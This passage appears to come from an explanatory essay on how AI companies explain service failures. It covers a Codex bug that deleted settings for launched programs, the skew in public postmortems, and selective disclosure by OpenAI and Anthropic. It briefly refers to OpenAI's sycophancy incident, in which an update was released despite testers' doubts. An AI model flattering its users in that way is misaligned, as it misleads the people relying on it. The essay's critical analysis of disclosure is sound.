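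The deletion happened before most of Codex's logging had started, so the investigation probably missed it for lack of data. Recording the settings that each launched program received would have exposed it. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed the fault and its effect on programs that use graphics processors. According to the message accompanying the fix, OpenAI's developers had added the deletion as a security precaution, not in response to a known threat. The fault affected only some users and cannot explain complaints from before October, but it shows that even a thorough investigation can miss a serious problem.

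Public postmortems give a skewed sample. A company can explain an incident only after somebody has noticed and diagnosed it, so the failures that are hardest to notice or diagnose are missing. Many easy ones are probably missing too, since a fault that monitoring catches in minutes rarely needs a long public explanation. Anthropic wrote on its status page for the August 2026 outage that it had identified the cause, but it never named the cause there. These reports can show that a particular limit occurs in real services, but not how often it does.

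The companies also choose what to disclose. Willison (2025), in a blog post about OpenAI's report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, recalls criticising the company's first account as "relatively thin". Anthropic called the routing fault resolved in its status notice of 9 September 2025, but wrote in its postmortem that the fix did not reach all of its own platform until 16 September.

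LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for leaving users without an explanation for seven weeks. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the technical causes in full. A company has an interest in attributing complaints to specific bugs it has already fixed. Admissions that make a company look bad are easier to believe, such as OpenAI's admission that it released the update despite its testers' doubts.

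Outsiders can check few of these explanations because the conversations, server records and evaluation results are private. The library fault was an exception because Codex's code is public, so johnzfitch could trace the fault to a particular change and publish a test that others could run.
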